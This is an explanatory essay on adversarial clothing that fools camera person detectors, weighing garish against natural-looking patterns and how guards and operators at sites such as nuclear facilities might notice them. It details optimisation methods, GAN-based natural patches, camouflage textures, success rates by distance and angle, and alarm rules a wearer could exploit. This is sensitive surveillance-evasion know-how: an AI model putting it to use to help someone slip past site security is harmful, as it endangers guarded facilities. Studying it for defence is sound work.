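# Conspicuous and natural-looking adversarial clothing: fooling the detector without alerting the guard

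## How person detectors, adversarial clothing and camera operators fit together

Adversarial clothing carries a printed pattern that causes person-detection software to miss the wearer. Researchers compute the pattern, print it on fabric, film people wearing it and count how often the software fails. The camera still works normally, so anyone watching the video can see the wearer plainly and may notice that the clothing looks odd. The garment therefore has two very different kinds of observer, the software and the people who watch alongside it.

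Much of the research considers only the software. In their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) named visibility to the human eye as the only limitation of such attacks, then played it down because humans are "seldom involved in most AI-based systems". Although that may be true of a shop that counts its customers, a nuclear site has guards who patrol, gate staff who check credentials, and operators who sit in front of the video that the software processes.

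### What a person detector outputs

A person detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes. Each box surrounds a region that may contain a person and has a confidence score from 0 to 1. Many of these boxes are useless, so whoever installs the detector sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Researchers often evaluate a detector over a range of thresholds, but, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out, a detector in use needs one fixed value, such as 0.5.

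Choosing that value is a compromise, because at 0.2 the software will keep many boxes around coat stands and shadows, while at 0.9 it will drop real people who are far away or in bad light. The best value also varies between detectors. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous sea currents in images, sets the threshold for each trained model after trying several values on a separate set of pictures.

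Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a man in a plain shirt scores 0.92. He changes into a shirt with an adversarial pattern, stands in the same spot, and scores 0.38. The software discards his box and raises no alarm. The pattern lowered his score below the threshold but left him visible in the image. Whether the software misses him depends on the threshold. At 0.3 it would have kept his box, but it would also have kept more false ones elsewhere.

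### How a printed pattern lowers the score

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most of these designs share. A program pastes a starting image onto the people in a large set of photographs and runs the detector. Because the detector is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation, the program can work out which way to shift each colour in the image to lower the detector's scores. It makes a small shift, pastes the result back and repeats. It also varies brightness, blur, size and angle at random, since a pattern that works in one photograph could easily fail on a moving body in real light.

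In symbols, the program searches for the pattern *p* that makes

average of S(*x* with *p*) + R(*p*)

as small as possible. Here *x* is a photograph from the set, S is the detector's score for the person in it, and R is a penalty that grows when the pattern has colours a printer cannot reproduce or abrupt, noisy transitions. Nothing in S refers to a human viewer. Designers who want a pattern that people will find ordinary have to build that demand into R, or restrict the images from which the program may choose.

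A pattern on adversarial clothing has to be strong enough for a camera to pick up from a distance, so a person can generally see it too. The earliest adversarial images were digital pictures with pixels changed too slightly for a person to notice, but Nguyen and colleagues explain that such faint changes quickly lose their effect under real imaging conditions.

An adversarial pattern works better against some detectors than others. In one experiment that Nguyen and colleagues summarise, researchers computed patches against the detector Faster R-CNN and placed them on simulated people. Eight patches on the body cut its detection accuracy from 100 to 17 percent. Patches from the same work lowered the accuracy of two other detectors, YOLO from 100 to 69 percent and SSD from 75 to 13 percent. A published figure for one detector is therefore a poor guide to how a pattern would perform against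 another.

The literature distinguishes patch-based attacks from texture-based ones. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines patch-based attacks as those that confine the pattern to a fixed region, such as a square, and texture-based attacks as those that spread it over a whole surface, such as an entire garment. Patch-based attacks include the first printed patch against person detectors and patches on the chest of a T-shirt.

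When someone wearing a chest patch turns, the camera captures only a distorted slice of it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, named this the segment-missing problem. Covering the garment with copies of the patch doesn't reliably solve it, because the camera may capture slices of several copies without a complete one. Hu and colleagues instead computed a texture of which any piece lowers the detector's score, wherever on the garment it appears. The change also matters to human viewers, because a texture alters the look of the whole outfit, while a square on the chest sits where people expect a logo or slogan.

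### Recall, average precision and attack success rate

Recall is the share of people in a set of pictures that the detector finds. If the pictures show ten people and the detector finds seven, recall is 0.7.

Average precision (AP) also takes account of false boxes. Before computing it, researchers need a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual one compares the detector's box with a box that a person has drawn by hand: the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, must reach at least 0.5. Then they rank all the boxes by confidence and go down the list. At each step they note precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, along with recall. Take a set of pictures with four people in it, for which the detector returns four boxes:

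| Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | a person | 1 of 1 = 1.00 | 1 of 4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | a person | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | a coat stand | 2 of 3 = 0.67 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | a person | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |

The detector never finds the fourth person. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, which here is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. The more an adversarial garment lowers AP, the stronger the attack.

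Since AP depends on the ranking of the boxes, *RipBench* can report it without choosing a threshold. If every confidence in the table were halved, the ranking would not change and AP would stay at 0.69, but software at a working site with a threshold of 0.5 would discard all four boxes and find nobody. Some researchers also discard the lowest-scoring boxes before ranking, as in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), so AP figures from different papers aren't automatically comparable.

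Attack success rate (ASR) is closer to what a security manager would want to know. It is the share of images or video frames in which the detector misses the wearer, by the study's own definition of a miss. To test their clothes, Hu and colleagues filmed each of three people twice, once indoors and once outdoors, turning slowly in a circle two metres from the camera. They took 32 frames from each of the six videos, 192 in all. If a detector missed the wearer in 144 of those frames, the ASR would be 75 percent. A stronger attack raises ASR and lowers AP.

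An attack's measured success rate depends on the test conditions. Nguyen and colleagues report that one adversarial T-shirt succeeded against a version of YOLO 74 percent of the time in digital tests and 57 percent of the time in physical tests. An average over frames also doesn't show whether the detector missed the wearer in one long run or at scattered moments, which is an important difference for an alarm.

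### Conspicuous, unnatural, suspicious

Writers on adversarial patches tend to use several words interchangeably when they discuss human observers. Sharma and colleagues describe patches as "noticeable" because of their "unnatural appearance", and a patch in the style of a QR code as an attempt to be less "suspicious". A garment can be noticeable, unnatural or suspicious without being the other two.

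A conspicuous garment draws the eye, and how much it does so depends partly on the background. Dark clothing, for example, stands out much more against a pale wall than against a dark one. An unnatural garment doesn't resemble the prints and textures people ordinarily see on clothes. A suspicious garment leads a guard or operator to look again, report the wearer or challenge them. Whether it does depends at least as much on the wearer, place and time as on the cloth.

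Conspicuous clothing is not necessarily suspicious. A hi-vis vest is conspicuous, but it is ordinary on a site with contractors, and a guard who notices it will usually have no reason to do anything. A plain grey jacket does not stand out, but it may well bring a challenge in a restricted area where everyone else is in overalls. Clothing can also look unnatural without being conspicuous. A muted pattern of smeared, half-formed shapes could look wrong to anyone who examined it and still attract no attention across a car park, while a loud floral shirt is conspicuous but natural.

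Some researchers doubt that a strange print would trouble anyone. Zhang and colleagues remark that people can print any texture or pattern on clothing, and they count conspicuous T-shirt patterns among the harmless details that a defence has to distinguish from an attack. That seems right for a city street, but a guard might react differently to the same T-shirt at a fenced site.

### From alarm to response

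The 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes how a guarded site should work. When a sensor raises an alarm, an operator in a central alarm station assesses what caused it, usually from video and sometimes from a guard's report from the scene. If the cause is an intruder, guards or a response force go to interrupt and stop that person. Fences and locked doors slow the intruder, but only delay after the first detection helps the response.

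The alarm need not come from a person detector. Sites also use microwave beams, infrared sensors and vibration sensors on fences, and a simple video motion sensor reacts to a change in the picture signal without classifying what moved. There is no particular reason to expect a pattern computed to lower a person detector's score to affect a microwave beam. Newer software combines several sensors. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) describes one such system, still in development at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which uses deliberate motion to separate intruders from weather, foliage and moving fences. In one series of trials, testers walked, ran, crawled on hands and knees and crawled on their bellies, 35 attempts each, and the system detected every attempt. Even with no misses, 35 attempts support a claim of only 92 percent detection,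 at 95 percent confidence.

The IAEA's 2025 guidance on evaluating such systems calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps, sensing and assessment. If both are 0.9, the probability of detection is 0.81. If a person detector is the only sensor covering an area and a garment cuts the probability of sensing there to 0.3, the probability of detection falls to 0.27. A flawless operator would raise it only to 0.30, because an operator can assess only the alarms that the detector raises.

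People can also start the detection process themselves. The IAEA counts a guard's or other employee's report of a suspicious incident as a beginning of detection, along with the discovery of an unauthorised person at an access point. Patrols and gate staff see people directly. Operators can watch the cameras without an alarm to prompt them, though they may not do so often, and what they can make out depends on the image resolution. The IAEA suggests 25 pixels per metre for sensing that something is present, about 125 for telling a person from an animal or blowing debris, and about 250 for identifying an individual. Someone half a metre wide at the shoulders would span roughly 12, 60 and 125 pixels respectively. At the lowest resolution, the operator would see hardly any of a printed pattern, whether or not it was garish.

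How much sites keep relying on people depends partly on policy. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) recommend that AI tools used against insider threats at nuclear facilities support human judgement rather than replace it. They list adversarial AI among the new threats that such tools bring. They also observe that automated access-control and patrol systems often act with limited human intervention in the immediate decision.

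Opinions differ on how well guards and camera operators protect against adversarial clothing. One view is that a garish garment gives its wearer away, because the pattern that defeats the software also catches a guard's or operator's attention. Another is that a natural-looking garment removes this human check, since it neither triggers an alarm nor gives anyone a reason to look twice. A third is that people watching cameras are a weak check on any garment, because without an alarm they may not be looking at the right screen.

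## The view that a garish garment gives its wearer away

A garish adversarial garment defeats its purpose if guards and operators notice the pattern that hides its wearer from the software. Hu, Kung and colleagues (a different team from the one that computed the all-over texture) made this argument in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021). They wrote that earlier designers had no control over appearance and produced "bright saturated colors with uncanny patterns", so attackers were "likely to get caught before being able to carry out the attack".

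The team gives no citation for that sentence, which appears in a review of earlier work and helps motivate its own natural-looking design. The sentence is a prediction about guards by researchers whose work is computing patterns, but it is plausible, and the early garments offer considerable support for it.

### The cardboard square

The first printed patch against person detectors was a square about 40 centimetres across, which a person held in front of the body rather than wore. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, of KU Leuven in Belgium, described it in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). Earlier attacks on object detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in build, pose and dress, so the Leuven team needed one image that would work on nearly anyone. They attacked YOLOv2, a detector that gives each candidate box one score for how likely it is to contain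 any object and another for how likely that object is to be a person.

Starting from random colours, the program minimised the usual sum of score and penalties, in this case

highest object score + *a* × roughness + *b* × unprintable colour

where *a* and *b* are weights that the team chose by trial. Roughness adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Unprintable colour adds up, over all the pixels, the distance from each one to the nearest colour that an ordinary printer can produce.

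Thys and colleagues then pasted their patches onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They treated the detector's own boxes as the correct answers, so recall without a patch was 100 percent by definition. At a threshold of 0.4, a square of random noise left recall at 87 percent, while a patch computed to lower the object score reduced it to 26 percent. A patch computed to lower only the person score was much less effective, leaving recall at 78 percent. The patch computed on the product of the two scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. It reduced recall to 39 percent.

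The team took these figures to be the share of a surveillance system's alarms that would still sound, so the best patch would prevent roughly three in four. They warned that intruders could "sneak around undetected" behind a small cardboard plate, and expected that a T-shirt print could make a person "virtually invisible for automatic surveillance cameras". They filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well when positioned correctly, but this evidence was weaker because they gave no success rate. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

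The word "automatic" is important in that claim. An intruder who crosses a yard with a coloured square of cardboard at his stomach, turning to keep it towards the camera, would look very suspicious to anyone watching. Thys and colleagues did not consider human observers.

### Why the patterns come out garish

Neither of the Leuven penalties rules out a garish patch. A glaring red adds nothing to the colour term if the printer can produce it. The roughness term discourages speckle but still allows strong contrast. For example, if 0 is black and 1 is white, the row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has five jumps and a roughness of 5. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has as much black and white but only one jump, so its roughness is 1. A program that has to keep roughness down will therefore tend to replace fine noise with large blocks of colour, which people can see from further away.

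The score term pushes in the same direction. If the same shift in a colour keeps lowering the score, the program repeats it until the colour reaches the printer's limit, and no term keeps the colour among the muted shades in the middle of the range. The patch also has to outweigh a lot of evidence that a person is there, because the wearer's head, arms and legs remain in view. Strong contrasts survive the random changes of brightness better than faint ones. Hu, Kung and colleagues similarly say that making the pattern stronger was the most direct way to improve the result, and that this usually produced patterns that grab attention.

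### From cardboard to cloth

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed their pattern on the front of a white T-shirt instead of on cardboard. Because cloth wrinkles as its wearer moves, they filmed people in a checkerboard shirt, tracked how the corners of the squares shifted, and allowed for that distortion when they computed the pattern. The T-shirt succeeded against YOLO 57 percent of the time in physical tests, compared with 18 percent for a patch made by the Leuven method and printed on the same kind of shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found a companion in ordinary clothes.

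The shirt's success depended on how well the camera could see it. It worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees off a straight-on view. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. These results support the self-defeat argument, because the print fools the detector mostly when an operator watching the same picture could also make it out. A guard on patrol may be close enough to see the shirt whether or not the camera shows the print clearly.

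The wearers also walked through an office, a car park and a busy crossroads, where the success rates were 73, 65 and 54 percent. Xu and colleagues counted the detector's errors but missed a good opportunity to find out what passers-by thought of the shirt.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tested more detectors and moved from posters to sweatshirts. They took 360 photographs at ten places, showing the wearer from the front and back at two distances, and included some without an adversarial garment for comparison. YOLOv2 drew no box around the wearer about half the time when the sweatshirt's pattern had been computed against it, but these patterns did not transfer well to other detectors. Larger versions of the pattern worked better than smaller ones, which again helps the guard, because a larger pattern is easier to notice.

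The strongest pattern is less likely to alert a guard. Wu and colleagues compared it to Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* because it seems to show a hazy crowd with people and umbrellas. A visitor to an art museum could wear such a pattern without attracting much comment. The team also pasted a piece of the real painting onto people in photographs to test whether it worked as well. YOLOv2's AP was 0.64 with no patch, 0.48 with a plain grey one, 0.43 with the Seurat and 0.11 with the computed pattern. When they photographed people holding a poster of the computed pattern upside down, it performed poorly.

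An upside-down poster has the same colours and is just as loud as an upright one. So neither loudness alone nor a general resemblance to the working pattern fools the detector. In the early designs, strong patterns also looked strange, largely because nobody had set up the program to separate the two. The self-defeat argument therefore holds against garments computed this way, but not against all adversarial clothing.

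### Spectacles, make-up and onlookers

Face recognition researchers considered onlookers before anyone had printed a patch against a person detector. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 paper by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, used printed patterns on the fronts of spectacle frames to make software mistake the wearer for somebody else. It defined an attack as inconspicuous if neither a person at the scene nor a person watching the camera feed would notice that an attack was under way.

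The definition covers both guards and operators. It still allows an onlooker to notice the spectacles, and even to find them loud, as long as they seem natural and don't suggest an attack. Sharif and colleagues wanted such attacks because they would survive a cursory check, and because the wearer could plausibly deny them by blaming the software's failure on chance. The Leuven roughness term comes from their paper, which used it partly to make the colours as smooth as those in natural images, so that the denial would be more believable. Thys and colleagues kept the term but used it only to avoid noisy images.

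Three of the researchers wore the frames themselves, and each avoided recognition in at least 80 percent of the pictures. The ordinary frames never worked for one of the three against one of the two systems, so the team had to enlarge them from about 6 percent of the face image to 10 percent, "at the cost of decreased inconspicuousness".

It is unclear whether even the smaller frames met the definition. Sharif and colleagues conceded that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human subjects could measure it properly, and they left such studies for later. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which proposes a rival attack using infrared light, calls the frames "so conspicuous, rousing suspicion from people around" the wearer. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Sharif and colleagues themselves later argued that the frames were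 still conspicuous, and turned to a model that generates more natural patterns. Since specialists disagree this much about one pair of spectacles, a designer's own opinion of a garment is weak evidence of how a guard would react to it.

Make-up is a clearer case. Computer vision dazzle combines stylised make-up with asymmetric hair to break up the features that software uses to find a face. The artist Adam Harvey developed his designs by watching how a common face detector behaved, and Sharif and colleagues remark that the results were conspicuous. They also imagine criminals who wear heavy make-up to get past a bank's surveillance system, and point out that it may draw bystanders' attention and that the police can then deal with them. Protesters in several movements have worn dazzle, and by most accounts it made them easy for people watching the monitors to pick out of a crowd.

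Other disguises also give their wearers away. Nguyen and colleagues describe a printed mask of another man's face that sells for 200 dollars. They expect it to get past most biometric scanners, but they find it creepy because the wearer's eyes don't line up with the holes.

Dazzle face paint and masks are an easier test of the argument than clothes, because people look at faces first and see a face painted in blocks far less often than an odd T-shirt. Even so, researchers tend to score a disguise by what the software does. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) began with 120 ideas for avoiding recognition and reduced them to seven disguises. Fourteen people wore these past cameras in a corridor, in a hall and at a control gate, and 39 people took part in a larger test at the gate. The team measured how well the disguises got past the recognition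 software, but a real gate would often have a guard as well.

### What a guarded site adds

The self-defeat argument is much stronger at a nuclear site than on a street or at a protest. Fewer people pass through a restricted area, and many of them know one another by sight. Work clothes or protective equipment may leave little room for personal taste. If the site also requires staff to challenge or report anyone who looks out of place, a person who notices a strange garment has a reason to act and somebody to tell.

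It is also practical to follow up every oddity when few people pass through an area. Suppose 5,000 people a day walk down a shopping street and one in fifty wears something loud. A guard who reported every loud shirt would file 100 reports a day and would soon give up. In a restricted area with 60 people a day, where one in a thousand wears clothes that break the norm, a guard following the same rule would file a report about every 17 days.

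The garment is not always what gives the wearer away, however. Guards who know every face will notice a stranger even in a plain grey jacket, so a garish print adds little to his risk. The garment matters more on a large site with many contractors, where strangers are common but a garish shirt might still stand out. An employee who means harm is a harder case, because his colleagues know him and may well tease him about a shirt that breaks the dress norm instead of reporting him.

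The argument also assumes that somebody looks at the wearer and then acts. As an invented example, suppose the software has a 0.9 chance of catching an intruder in plain clothes. Guards and operators look at him on 40 percent of occasions and act on half of those, so they have a 0.2 chance of catching him. If the software and the people succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them catches him is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

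If he wears a garish garment that cuts the software's chance of catching him to 0.3, and everyone who looks at it acts, the chance that a person catches him doubles to 0.4. His total chance of getting caught is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Hu, Kung and colleagues would be right that he is likely to get caught. But he would be even more likely to get caught in plain clothes, so the garment would not be self-defeating. Its advantage would disappear only if people looked at him and acted on about 89 percent of occasions.

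## The view that a natural-looking garment removes the human check

If the pattern on an adversarial garment passes for an ordinary print, a guard can look straight at it without noticing anything unusual. The self-defeat argument depends on a strange pattern catching someone's eye, so it doesn't apply to such a garment. Hu, Kung and colleagues, who made that argument in 2021, recognised this and treated it as a security problem. They wrote that natural-looking patches "can not only fool detectors but also prevent suspicion from humans", and set out to show that such patches exist. Nguyen and colleagues also say in their survey that patterns resembling real objects avoid human attention.

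In the invented example used earlier, the intruder in a garish garment had a 0.58 chance of getting caught. Suppose he wears a natural-looking garment that fools the software just as well. People still look at him 40 percent of the time, but they act on only half of those occasions, as they would if he wore plain clothes, so his total chance of getting caught falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The natural look could also make the pattern less effective against the software. If the software's chance of catching him rose from 0.3 to 0.475, his total chance would be back at 0.58.

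Even so, such a garment removes only part of the human check. Guards can still see the wearer, and at best they react to him as they would to a man in ordinary clothes, whom they may also challenge because they don't know his face or because he has no business being there. In a yard that should be empty at night, everyone who sees an intruder will probably act, whatever he is wearing. With the same figures, his chance of getting caught there is 0.58 in either garment. The natural look makes a difference in places where people come and go all day, such as an entrance or a car park.

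### Searching among pictures instead of pixels

The Leuven program could give every pixel of its patch any printable colour. Most of the images it could make look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs of anything. Since the program kept whatever lowered the detector's score, it was very unlikely to produce a picture of a dog.

Researchers trying to understand neural networks had already run into this problem. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched for the image that most strongly activates a given neuron in an image classifier. Earlier programs had adjusted the pixels directly and produced images that nobody could interpret. Hand-written rules, such as blurring or a penalty on roughness like the one in the Leuven formula, helped somewhat. The paper instead used an image prior, a network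 trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program adjusted only those numbers, so it could only produce pictures the network could generate.

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, a paper from the following year, applied a similar idea to attacks. Its search began with the list of numbers that corresponds to a real input, then tried random lists farther and farther from it until one produced something a classifier got wrong.

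Hu, Kung and colleagues applied this approach to patches against person detectors. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the other network learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. As the second network improves, the generator learns to produce more convincing pictures. After training, the generator can produce pictures by itself.

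The team's main generator was BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. The version the team used takes a category, such as "dog", and a list of 120 numbers called the latent vector, and generates a 128-by-128-pixel image. The image contains 49,152 colour values, so a program that adjusts the latent vector has about 400 times fewer numbers to change than one that adjusts the pixels.

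In symbols, the program searches for the latent vector *z* that makes

average of S(*x* with G(*z*)) + R(G(*z*))

as small as possible, where G(*z*) is the picture that the generator draws from *z*. This is the same formula as for the garish patches, with G(*z*) in place of the free pattern *p*. At each step the program changes the latent vector slightly, the generator draws a slightly different dog, and the detector scores the people in the photographs again. The formula still doesn't mention a human viewer. The natural look comes entirely from the limited choice of pictures.

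### Why a bound keeps the picture realistic

A generator doesn't guarantee a realistic picture, because it draws something for any list of numbers (a latent vector), including lists unlike those used in training. The training numbers came from a standard normal distribution, in which about 95 percent of values lie between −2 and 2 and only about one in 16,000 is further than 4 from zero. The generator therefore learned to draw convincing dogs from numbers fairly close to zero. If a latent vector is full of 30s, it may well draw a smear of fur-coloured shapes. A program that uses only the detector's score to choose the numbers can easily reach such extreme values.

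Hu, Kung and colleagues prevented this with a bound, τ. After each step, the program resets any number in the latent vector above τ to τ, and any number below −τ to −τ. For example, if τ is 1, the vector (0.4, −1.7, 3.2) becomes (0.4, −1, 1). If τ is 4, it stays the same. A tight bound keeps the search close to values that were common in the generator's training.

Brock and colleagues had already shown that pictures generated near the centre of that region are better individually but less varied as a group. They redrew every random number that was too far from zero, and with a very tight limit the pictures came out nearly alike. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a similar effect in a generator of faces, where the centre corresponds to a sort of average face.

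Loosening the bound gives the search more pictures to choose from while keeping all the earlier ones, so the strongest available pattern is at least as strong as before, and usually stronger. But many of the added pictures look wrong, so the designer trades realism for strength.

Hu, Kung and colleagues give another reason to expect this trade-off, which they call inevitable. Detectors train on very large numbers of ordinary photographs and learn to ignore most of the variation in them, so the more natural a patch looks, the closer it comes to what the detector has learned to ignore. This seems a good reason to expect natural-looking patches to lose some effectiveness, but it doesn't settle how much. Later designers have tried to reduce the loss with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

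The team's evidence for the trade-off is modest. They made five patches whose latent vectors strayed different distances from zero, and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The less natural the patch, the lower the detector's AP. Five patches and ten people are too few to show much about the exact shape of the relationship, but another group found the same pattern. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried the method against YOLOv3-tiny, a small, fast version of YOLO. AP was 23.43 percent under a tight bound and 13.21 percent under a much looser one, but the looser bound made the pictures unrealistic and conspicuous. When the program also had to allow for noise, rotation and creases in the cloth, both patches were weaker, and AP rose to 29.82 and 21.53 percent. Guesmi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had a motive to find weaknesses, though here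 they agree with the original team.

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) were more optimistic in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*. They found that a pretrained GAN produced realistic-looking patches that performed about as well as conventional ones. How much effectiveness a patch loses by looking realistic evidently depends on the task and on the conventional patch used for comparison.

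### How well the dog patch worked

Hu, Kung and colleagues tested their patches on 288 pedestrian photographs and, like the Leuven team, counted the detector's performance without a patch as 100 percent. Against YOLOv4-tiny, another small version of YOLO, a plain grey patch lowered AP to 64.74 percent by covering part of the body. The team's dog patch lowered it to 8.67 percent, and the 2019 Leuven patch to 3.25 percent. Measured from the plain grey result, the dog patch lowered AP by about 91 percent as much as the Leuven patch did, while looking like a picture that somebody might choose to wear.

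The Leuven patch, however, was stronger than the team's matching patch against all six detectors compared. The dog patch computed against YOLOv4-tiny also barely lowered Faster R-CNN's AP, which was 59.97 percent with the dog and 61.54 percent with plain grey.

The team could also choose the subject of the picture. A penguin, a bulbul (a songbird) and a peacock gave AP values of 12.57, 23.4 and 25.16 percent against the detectors for which the program had computed them. Cartoon faces from a different generator were weaker still, at 34 to 40 percent. The range of subjects may matter more to guards than the loss of strength, because they could learn to recognise the Leuven patch from a poster, but not every animal that a generator can draw.

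To measure how natural the patches looked, the team ran two surveys with 24 people each. Participants in the first saw 15 patches, three by the team and the rest by Thys and colleagues or Wu and colleagues, and voted for every patch that looked natural. Two of the team's patches got 16 and 18 votes. A patch by Thys and colleagues got two, but one by Wu and colleagues got 12, so half the participants thought an older patch looked natural too.

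The second survey mixed six of the team's patches with six real pictures. All 24 participants voted for a real photograph of a dog, while 15 voted for a generated patch. The team attributed the gap to the limits of GANs at the time and expected better generators to close it. Since the participants judged pictures rather than people at a gate, their votes are at best indirect evidence of how a guard would react.

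The team then printed the dog patch on a T-shirt. One person wore it, and another stood alongside in an ordinary shirt. Both were about two metres from the camera and took small steps forwards, backwards and sideways. YOLOv4-tiny found the person in the ordinary shirt every time. Its recall for the person wearing the patch was about 24 percent in a laboratory and a living room, 38 percent in a hallway, 43 percent on grass and 44 percent on a balcony.

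Whether recall of 24 percent would defeat an alarm depends on how the site has set it up. If the software checks one frame a second, it will detect the wearer about 14 times a minute, so an alarm that needs only one detection would sound almost immediately. If the alarm needs five detections in a row, to reduce false alarms, and each frame is independent of the last, any given run of five frames has less than a one in a thousand chance of setting it off. Real frames aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a rule meant to reduce false alarms can help the wearer.

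The shirt was also less effective when the wearer's body was rotated. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, recall outdoors was 51 percent when the wearer faced the camera and 82 percent when the wearer's body was rotated. The detector's average confidence for the wearer was 0.89 without the patch, 0.50 with the patch facing the camera, and 0.63 with the body rotated. Many of the missed detections must therefore have been just below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would probably have recovered a good share of them, but with more false boxes.

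In digital tests, the team turned, shifted, creased, blurred and partly covered the patch, all together. AP rose to 63.37 percent, about the same as for a plain grey patch without distortion. When the team accounted for the distortions while computing the patch, AP fell only to 60.44 percent. The team suspected that the latent space might be too limited to contain an image that works under all the distortions. If so, restricting the patch to that space to make it look natural also makes it less robust.

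### From a dog to a whole outfit

Covering a garment with copies of the patch can make it work from more angles. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this spoils the natural look. They wrote that a dog's head on the front of a T-shirt looks natural, but the same head all over it looks "weird". They also described the all-over texture of 2022, which some of them had worked on, as very conspicuous.

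They didn't explain why, but it is probably because people expect one large picture on the chest of a T-shirt, and small motifs or an abstract pattern when a print covers the whole garment. The dog has to be large enough for a camera to pick up, so repeating it would cover the shirt in big identical faces, some of them cut in half by a seam or disappearing under an arm. The shirt would look wrong even if each face looked fine by itself.

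Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore imitated a fabric instead of a picture. They chose camouflage because it is a common texture in everyday clothes, and they wanted the pattern to look like familiar cloth, not to hide the wearer against the background. Camouflage consists of irregular blotches in a few colours, so it has no right way up and no outline that a seam could spoil. A program can also move a blotch a few centimetres without anyone noticing, because there is no correct arrangement to compare it with, whereas anyone would notice if a dog's eye moved by the same amount.

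For this design, the team wrote the restriction by hand instead of using a model trained on photographs. They allowed the program a small set of colours, which it arranged into blotches. They still faced the same trade-off, so the garment they made was a compromise. With more freedom over individual pixels, the attack succeeded more often but the result looked less like camouflage, and with full freedom it looked somewhat strange.

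The team also questioned how earlier studies had counted successes. Under the usual overlap requirement of 0.5, a detector might draw a box that is much too big and still show clearly that somebody is there, yet the study would record a miss. So the team recalculated the ASR against Faster R-CNN in digital tests, with lower overlap requirements:

| Pattern covering the clothes | ASR at overlap 0.5 | ASR at overlap 0.1 | ASR at overlap 0.01 |
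|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-looking patch of 2021, repeated | 67.40% | 43.66% | 42.47% |
| All-over texture of 2022 | 99.98% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| Camouflage of 2023 | 99.52% | 99.21% | 95.18% |

The all-over texture, which looks almost perfect under the usual rule, looks almost useless under the most lenient one. An intruder alarm doesn't need a precisely placed box, so the lower requirements are closer to what matters at a guarded site. The camouflage did well under every requirement, which makes it better evidence for the natural-looking view than the dog patch. Hu, Chu and colleagues used a requirement of 0.1 for their main results.

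In the physical test, three actors wearing the T-shirts and trousers turned slowly in a circle three metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85.94 percent, or 165 of 192 frames. Clothes with random camouflage scored 0 percent, so the success came from the arrangement of the blotches, not from camouflage as such. A third set, with a pattern computed without allowing for how clothes stretch and fold, scored only 19.27 percent.

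The wearer had to be close to the camera, as the ASR stayed above 61.5 percent at distances under 4 metres but fell at longer range. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) later retested the camouflage on computer-generated images against YOLOv5 and found a similar fall, from 65.2 percent at 3 metres to 29.1 percent at 9 metres. Random camouflage scored 32.2 percent at 9 metres, so the computed pattern gave no advantage over it at that distance. In the same paper's main comparison, the ASR was 73.6 percent for the camouflage, 37.7 percent for the natural-looking patch of 2021 and 12.8 percent for random camouflage. Wang and colleagues have a rival design to promote, and a digital retest is weaker evidence than filming the clothes, but the fall with distance is to be expected.

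A natural look is therefore most useful in a corridor or at a gate, where the camera is close enough for the pattern to work and a guard may be close enough to examine it. A garish garment would be most likely to give its wearer away there. A camera that covers a fence line or a large yard usually looks across much more than 4 metres, and at that range neither the pattern nor its appearance is likely to make much difference.

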